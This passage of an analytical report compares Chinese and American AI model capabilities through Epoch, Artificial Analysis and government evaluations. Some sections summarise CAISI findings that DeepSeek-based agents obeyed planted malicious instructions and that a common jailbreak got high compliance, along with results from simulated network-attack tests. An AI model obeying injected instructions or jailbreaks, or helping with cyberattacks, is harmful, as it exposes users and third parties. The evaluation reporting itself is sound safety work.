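Under this rule, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then shrinks suddenly. On the scores Epoch published in September 2026, the gap was 7.1 months on 15 July, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model. It fell to 4.4 months the next day, when Kimi K3 was released. By 13 August, with no better Chinese model out, it was back up to 5.3 months. A gap calculated on the day of a major Chinese launch will therefore usually be lower than the average.

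The gap in months also depends on the one-point tolerance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, was 1.22 points above Kimi K3, just too many to count as equal. With a tolerance of 1.25 points, the count would have started on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and K3 would have been 2.8 months behind on its release date instead of 4.4.

Epoch AI reported a similar effect when it compared open-weight with closed models between January and May 2026. Using the same scores, it found that open models were four months behind on average if they counted as caught up once the older closed model was not significantly better, and six months behind if the open model's estimated score had to be higher.

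### The Kimi K3 calculation

scaling01 began with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines tests with fixed weights into a score from 0 to 100. Kimi K3 came between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. That made it between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind, or about 1.5 months after allowing for how close it was to each. Trend lines for the two countries gave 2.9 months.

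Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 first predicted a score of about 158 from the model's Artificial Analysis score, since the two indexes are closely related. Epoch then published results on some individual benchmarks, and scaling01 combined these with Moonshot's own figures to calculate a preliminary score of 155.5. That score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind these models. The trend lines gave a gap of 6.1 months.

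Epoch later published a score of 157.3 for K3, nearly two points higher but still between the same two OpenAI models. Its 90 per cent interval ran from 154.7 to 159.7. If K3's true score were at the bottom of that interval, the first American model to beat it would have been GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025, and the gap would be 7.1 months. At the top of the interval, the gap would be 2.8 months. This check is rough because it treats the American scores as exact, but it suggests that a gap quoted to a tenth of a month is much less certain than it looks.

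To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. If Chinese models kept to their overall trend, one would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its release. On Moonshot's steeper trend, this would happen on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the release. The table gives the main results.

| Question | Method | Result |
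|---|---|---|
| How far behind was Kimi K3? | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| How far behind were Chinese models? | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| How far behind was Kimi K3? | Preliminary ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| How far behind were Chinese models? | Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| How long to match Mythos Preview? | ECI, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 months |
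| How long to match Mythos Preview? | ECI, Zhipu's trend | 8.8 months |
| How long to match Mythos Preview? | ECI, trend for all leading Chinese models | 11 months |

The forecasts are the weakest of these figures. The 90 per cent interval for the overall Chinese trend alone runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months. The target is also uncertain, because Epoch had no general score for Mythos Preview and scaling01 instead used an estimate of 161, converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a profile of the group, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because they rely mostly on internal benchmarks that overlap little with the public data.

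Extending the trend lines further gives contradictory predictions. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on the ECI.

The backward-looking results differ mainly because the two indexes reward different abilities. Tests of agents and short programming tasks, which are among Kimi K3's strengths, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI has no hand-chosen weights, and good results on harder benchmarks raise a model's score more. On FrontierMath, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

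Moonshot's launch announcement was more favourable to K3 than either index. It reported results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested cybersecurity or how well the model handles very long texts. scaling01 concluded that K3 was comparable to the American frontier in coding but not overall. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged it to be at least four months behind overall, and guessed six.

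Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show how a model's ability differs between fields. For the first two, it keeps its estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and slope but recalculates the models' abilities using only the tests in that field. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The frontier has recently taken more than four months to gain 5 points.

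Which index is better depends on the question. scaling01 calls the Artificial Analysis index a measure of "everyday usefulness", which may reasonably matter more than expert mathematics to a company choosing a model for a coding tool. Its shorter gap may also be more relevant to the argument that Chinese companies can win in applications. A government worried about which country will first have a model that can do advanced research would have more reason to look at the ECI.

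The same disagreement came up with Moonshot's next model. On one new index, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, it was still 11 to 12 points below the top closed models. A headline could use either figure, but they don't contradict each other, because the first measures days behind one particular model and the second measures points behind the best ones.

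### Scores that developers report themselves

Developers report many of the scores used in such comparisons. Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), checked how far those scores can be trusted. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) covers 447 models and 291 benchmarks but found only 194 cases in which the developer and an independent tester had comparable scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

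In those cases the developer's score was on average 5.0 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. A developer may know better how to prompt its own model or may allow it more time, so the higher score needn't be dishonest. But the difference is large compared with the gap between models. For a model that scores about 50 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, 5 extra percentage points look like 2 points of ability, or about seven weeks of progress at the frontier. An analyst who compared a Chinese developer's own figures with independent results for an American model could miss a gap of that size.

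Donahue found no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese developers (p = 0.29). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce one at least this large 29 per cent of the time. This is some evidence against the idea that only Chinese developers exaggerate, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 194 cases.

The study also compared three measures of the gap, on which the American lead ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent as of February 2026, according to Donahue in *About This Project*. Like the Arena percentages, these figures are hard to interpret as differences in ability, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast each measure has been rising.

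Epoch tries to limit the problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report a model's scores, good or bad.

### What a count of months leaves out

An independent tester can still get a misleading score if the test questions were in the model's training data, or if the developer trained the model on very similar tasks. A held-out benchmark, whose questions the tester keeps private, largely keeps the questions out of the training data and makes it harder to train on similar tasks. Epoch notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that developers of open-weight models may work harder to improve their public scores. Most of the leading Chinese models have been open, so public benchmarks probably make the gap between the countries look smaller than it is.

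scaling01 gives an example from cybersecurity. On many of the coding benchmarks that Zhipu reported, GLM-5.2 was close to Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks older. On simulated network attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, it was only as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Zhipu may have trained its model narrowly for the coding tests, or it may simply have put less effort into cybersecurity.

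The usual scores also don't account for how much computation a model uses to reach them. According to thezvi, Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol uses in similar tests. At July 2026 prices, K3 could use three times as many output tokens as Fable and still cost slightly less, but the user would probably wait longer, and whoever ran the model would need more computing power for each task. scaling01 adds that in a serious conflict, the number of copies of a model a country could run would matter as well as how good each copy was.

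Unreleased models are another difficulty. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that date would add about 1.4 months to each of scaling01's forward-looking gaps, although the February version may not have been the same model. Chinese developers also use their models internally before release, so the gap between the models the laboratories have is larger than the gap between releases only if American companies wait longer to release theirs. scaling01 thinks they do, and guesses that their more thorough safety testing could add another month.

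The amount of progress made in a month also varies. The highest ECI score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models, and has risen by about 14 points a year since. A Chinese model 7 points behind would be 14 months behind at the old pace and 6 months behind at the new one. The gap in months can therefore shrink by more than half while the difference in ability stays the same.

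## What the US government's tests of Chinese models found

CAISI avoids some of these problems by running American and Chinese models itself, partly on private tests. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models at its release, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. It has done so for several models since September 2025 and has changed its methods in that time.

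### DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, a revised R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1. The American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

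CAISI also tested security and found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These results matter to a company choosing a model for an application, but they don't measure how capable the model is.

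The finding on cost was more surprising because DeepSeek has a reputation for low prices. One of the American models cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly describes the cybersecurity results, but the models were almost level on some tests of knowledge.

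CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and published the results on 12 December. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with V3.1 for comparison.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybersecurity | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
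| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Science | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat Kimi K2 Thinking on seven of the eight tests, despite being three months older. The exception was SMT 2025, a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament. Kimi also beat Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics tests, so its ranking varied by subject.

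CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits the gains of about a point in software and knowledge better than the gains of about 7 points in mathematics and 14 points on CVE-Bench. CAISI did not give a lag in months. It noted that few people had taken up the model, with Hugging Face downloads a month after release at only 10 per cent of R1's at the same age.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

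CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and published the results on 1 May 2026. It ran the model on cloud-based Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other, ARC-AGI-2, is the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning. CAISI used the test's "semi-private" questions, which a limited number of outside organisations may have seen.

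The public tests include CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult cybersecurity challenges, and SWE-Bench Verified, in which models must fix reported faults in real software projects. FrontierScience contains olympiad and research-level science problems, and the three mathematics tests use problems for advanced high school students.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
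|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
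| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Overall rating | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro came within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, within 6 on both science tests and within 7 on SWE-Bench Verified. On the other three benchmarks it was 33 to 39 points behind. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, mostly by only a point or two. Opus 4.6 was about two months older.

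The close results in mathematics are weak evidence that the models are equally good at it, because all four scored at least 90 per cent. FrontierScience, where V4 Pro was only 5 points behind, is better evidence because neither model scored near the top of the scale.

Two of the three wide gaps were on the held-out tests, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained its model on tasks like those in public benchmarks. The results of the two software tests also fit this explanation, since V4 Pro trailed by 7 points on the public one and by 34 on the private one. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had almost the same scores as V4 Pro on both, and the third wide gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. V4 Pro may therefore have been weaker than GPT-5.5 overall, with the difference showing only on harder tests.

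### What 460 points mean for one task

CAISI calculates the overall ratings with a simple form of item response theory, in which tasks differ in difficulty but all have the same slope. Each additional 200 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a given task by about three. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 and a 90 per cent chance means odds of 9. In later reports, CAISI describes the same scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which is equivalent to a factor of about 3.2 for every 200.

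GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro. Its odds of solving a given task were therefore higher by a factor of:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

What this means in practice depends on the task.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

A user might never notice the difference on an easy task, but on a hard one it could decide whether the model is worth using. If an application needs ten such tasks in a row to succeed, and each succeeds independently, a model with a 93 per cent chance on each task has about a 50 per cent chance of completing all ten. At 50 per cent per task, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

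A fourteenfold difference in odds on each task looks smaller in a benchmark's overall score, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro has a 90 per cent chance on half the tasks and a 10 per cent chance on the rest. It would score 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 would score about 80 per cent, a fourfold difference in odds.

The ratings also have margins of error. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the lead is 460 points, plus or minus about 40, and the factor is between 11 and 18. V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is less certain because it is slightly smaller than its margin of error.

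CAISI converts the ratings into a time gap by drawing a trend line through each country's frontier models, and the American line is roughly eight months ahead. CAISI also found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If GPT-5's rating was near 800, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in those eight months, or about 58 a month. V4 Pro's margin of error, 28 points, would then equal only about half a month of American progress.

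The choice of tests makes a much bigger difference. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not pick them by their results. DeepSeek could choose which results to publish, so CAISI's estimate is more credible, but both estimates depend on what the tests cover.

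### What V4 Pro cost to run

CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs with those of one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. CAISI left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle that test's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

The result varies partly because neither model has the lower price for everything. The table gives the developers' prices per million tokens.

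| Type of token | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Reading a million tokens of new documents and writing 100,000 tokens of summaries would cost $2.09 with V4 Pro and $1.20 with GPT-5.4 mini. A coding agent that repeatedly reads the same files might use half a million tokens of new input, ten million of stored input and one million of output, which would cost about $4.50 with V4 Pro and $5.63 with GPT-5.4 mini. Both examples assume that the two models need the same number of tokens, which they often won't.

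CAISI avoided that assumption by measuring what each model cost to run. But it counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which a customer also pays for.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a shorter lag for that model, which Zhipu released on 16 June. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

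Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1.

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about 2 points of each other on all seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity on which both were tested, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on two. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with an American model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December.

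Part of the drop in the estimated lag from eight months to six may reflect GLM-5.2's better performance in cybersecurity, where it scored 39.3 per cent on CTF-Archive-Diamond against an estimated 32 for V4 Pro. But CAISI had also changed its tests. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no results for ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5. The drop is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers were catching up.

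The security results had improved since 2025. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked an agent built on GLM-5.2, but it was less resistant than the American models to attacks designed specifically for it.

### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. They ran only a few tests, all in cybersecurity, because of how the model was hosted. The assessment therefore doesn't include an estimate of how far behind K3 was overall.

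The first test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did not reach the most serious level of attack on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

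The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten.

The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, as TechInformed points out. K3 therefore did a smaller share of the work than reaching step 17 of 32 suggests. The difference between 17 and 28.5 steps probably understates how far ahead the American models were.

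UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge limits to these tests. They estimated K3's overall ability in cybersecurity from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route its designers had deliberately left open. One success in ten shows that K3 could attack a small, badly protected network without help, but provides little evidence of how it would perform against a well-defended one.

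The size of the gap also depends on the American models chosen for comparison. In its GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier, CAISI had given ExploitBench scores of 38.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Claude Mythos Preview. By those scores, K3 was only about 6 points behind Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks older. This comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4 to 24 between the two reports.

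K3 looked much stronger on public rankings. It tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's text ranking at its launch, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The two results are compatible because few requests on Arena resemble a 20-hour attack on a network.

Later Chinese models have done better in cybersecurity. NIST lists another item on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which came out in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that this model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

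In December the UK institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on two new simulated networks. The numbers are small. K3.1 Pro completed the first attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, and on a harder version K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Neither broke into the institute's most difficult network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had, so the best American models were still ahead.

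### Objections to the tests

Outsiders cannot check the results on PortBench, because CAISI has not published the tasks. CAISI has promised a fuller description of the test, which it values because developers cannot have trained on it. The ARC-AGI-2 results are easier to check, because an independent foundation controls the questions and could test the same models.

This objection affects the number of months much more than the ranking. GPT-5.5 beat or tied with V4 Pro on all nine benchmarks, so it would stay ahead without the two held-out tests. But its lead would probably shrink, because V4 Pro did much better on most of the remaining tests.

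The weighting of the tests has a similar effect. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, and does the same for the benchmarks within each field. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each the only test in their field, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics test counts for a fifteenth. The three tests on which V4 Pro did worst make up half of its rating. No choice of weights could put V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.5, but some would put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, since each of the two beat the other on some tests.

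One could also object that CAISI limited computation by tokens rather than dollars. It allowed each model the equivalent of one million output tokens per task on PortBench and the cybersecurity challenges, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. It set the same limits for every model to make the results comparable. A dollar limit would have let models with cheap tokens work longer, which might have helped V4 Pro. Here too, the choice probably affected the size of the gap, though it could also have changed the order of models that are close together.

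CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This does not affect the ranking or the gap in months, since the ratings do not include cost. Comparing models of similar ability is reasonable, because a customer who pays more for GPT-5.5 also gets a better model. But the filter removed every expensive American model, and customers would save the most per token by replacing one of those with V4 Pro. A company therefore cannot use the result to estimate how much it would save by switching from GPT-5.5 to V4 Pro, or how much more work would fail if it did.

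UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for the cybersecurity tests to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on, which may refuse much of the same work. The safeguards on K3, the Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Although the American models were more capable, an attacker with only public access might still get more help from K3. This could reverse the ranking for someone who wants to know what criminals can use today, though not for someone comparing the two countries' technology.

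The most general objection is that one of the rivals runs the tests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is titled with the centre's current name, the centre's mandate includes assessing "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards". A biased tester could distort both the ranking and the estimated gap in months, for example by choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly or setting them up carelessly.

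CAISI's methods offer some protection against this. Besides choosing its tests in advance and reproducing some of the developers' scores, CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, including V4 Pro's lower costs. Epoch AI, which is not part of any government, also ranks the best American models ahead of the best Chinese ones.

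Not all American officials have a reason to play down Chinese models. A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes their performance as "near-frontier" and calls for measures against their spread in the United States. A committee that wants such measures has some reason to stress how capable the models are, while a commerce secretary promoting American technology has a reason to stress how far behind they are. A model that is eight months behind could be described either way.

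## The gap in public rankings from 2023 to late 2026

CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at eight months, one of the longer lags published in 2026. Other organisations that year put the gap at four months, 6 per cent, 3 points and 18 points, and three reports called it the smallest on record. Most of these figures come from a few rankings, which use different tests and sometimes changed them during the year.

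### 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI has the longest record. On its Capabilities Index (ECI), American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The longest gap was probably the time it took for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If so, Zhou Hongyi's estimate in November 2023 of one to one and a half years was about right. The shortest may have been the four months between OpenAI's preview of o1 and DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025.

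The gap widened considerably during 2025, which the average does not show. By Epoch AI's later estimates, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July, within 2 points of Grok 4, released that month by the American company xAI. In December the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 146.5, less than a point above Qwen3-235B, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2. The 90 per cent intervals for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro overlap slightly, so the size of the lead is uncertain. But two other Chinese flagships of that autumn, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored about 145, so DeepSeek's score is unlikely to be a fluke.

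### January to June 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4 of its Intelligence Index in January. At the time, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ranked fifth in the world, only 4 points behind the leader, and other Chinese models ranked eighth and ninth, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

Stanford's AI Index used Arena ratings from March to calculate an American lead of 2.7 per cent, and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The ECI showed a much larger lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released that month, scored 157.7, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. With that lead, GPT-5.4 Pro would score about 72 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where Kimi scored 50 per cent. Arena's voters preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one only about 56 per cent of the time.

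Between January and May, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap was nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States, because the best open models were Chinese and the best Chinese models were mostly open. In April, for example, the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

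Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap between US and Chinese models at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The figures apparently come from LiveBench, a public ranking whose organisers regularly replace the questions. Two Chinese models entered its list of leaders in June.

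The same article attributes the change to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of the global ranking in agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps). A single strong model can therefore change this measure a lot. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a different set of tasks and found it comparable to an American model that was six months older.

On 14 July Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and closed models at 3 per cent. Its report found that open models had caught up in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, while closed ones still led in reasoning and complex agent work, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. This makes its admission that closed models were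 still better at reasoning more credible.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 two days after Mozilla's report. By Moonshot's own figures, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of 35 benchmarks but lost to Claude Fable 5 on most of them.

Outside rankings placed K3 near the top. NeuronFeed reported that K3 came fourth on the Intelligence Index with 57 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in first with 61, and called this the smallest margin yet. Arena's voters put K3 level with GPT-5.6 Sol on text and ahead of Fable 5 on web pages. Epoch gave it 157.3 on the ECI, about 5 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. That was closer than any Chinese model had come since the summer of 2025.

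K3's clearest weakness was advanced mathematics. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, some American models' odds of solving a problem were roughly fourteen times K3's. CAISI had found about the same ratio of odds, on average, between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 was also well behind the American models in hacking tests run by the British and American governments.

The release unsettled stock markets even though K3 did not lead any of the broad indexes. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described a fear that models would become a commodity if open ones stayed good enough at a fraction of the price, which would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins.

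They also thought K3 mattered more than DeepSeek's R1 had in early 2025. They said nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's revenue came from. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but the distinction is useful because R1 became famous mainly for its benchmark scores and low cost. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, drew a narrower conclusion from K3, that Zhipu's success in June had not been "a one-off".

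### September and October 2026

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis added a test of long office projects and a test of reading PDF documents to its index, and gave more weight to held-out questions. It removed the science test GPQA Diamond because the best models now scored too high for it to separate them.

Mozilla updated its report on 15 September, using data from the beginning of the month, just before that change. The best open model was 3 points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index, at 60 per cent of the price, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also estimated a gap of about 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

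On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This figure may continue Bloomberg Intelligence's series, which had also reached a record low in June. The article emphasised that more Chinese developers were matching DeepSeek's advances.

Two weeks later, the ECI suggested the opposite. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported scores of 169 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 comes from an earlier round, and Epoch re-estimates every score when new results arrive, as *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, so the leaders' apparent lead of nearly 12 points over K3 is uncertain. Astra's first score was 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but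 not on software engineering*. K3 was about 9 points below that. The October scores don't include K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot unveiled the day they came out.

The largest jump in any ranking came on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index. The best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, a gap of 12 points compared with 3 on the old version. Users could not yet download K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models they could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, while Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36.

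Version 5 weights office work, coding, science and general ability equally. According to Huxiu, tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60 per cent of the total, up from 45 per cent, and four complex agent tasks make up 55 per cent. Either change could lower Chinese models' scores. CAISI's earlier results did not show whether these models did worse because they were trained for public tests or because they were weaker at harder tasks.

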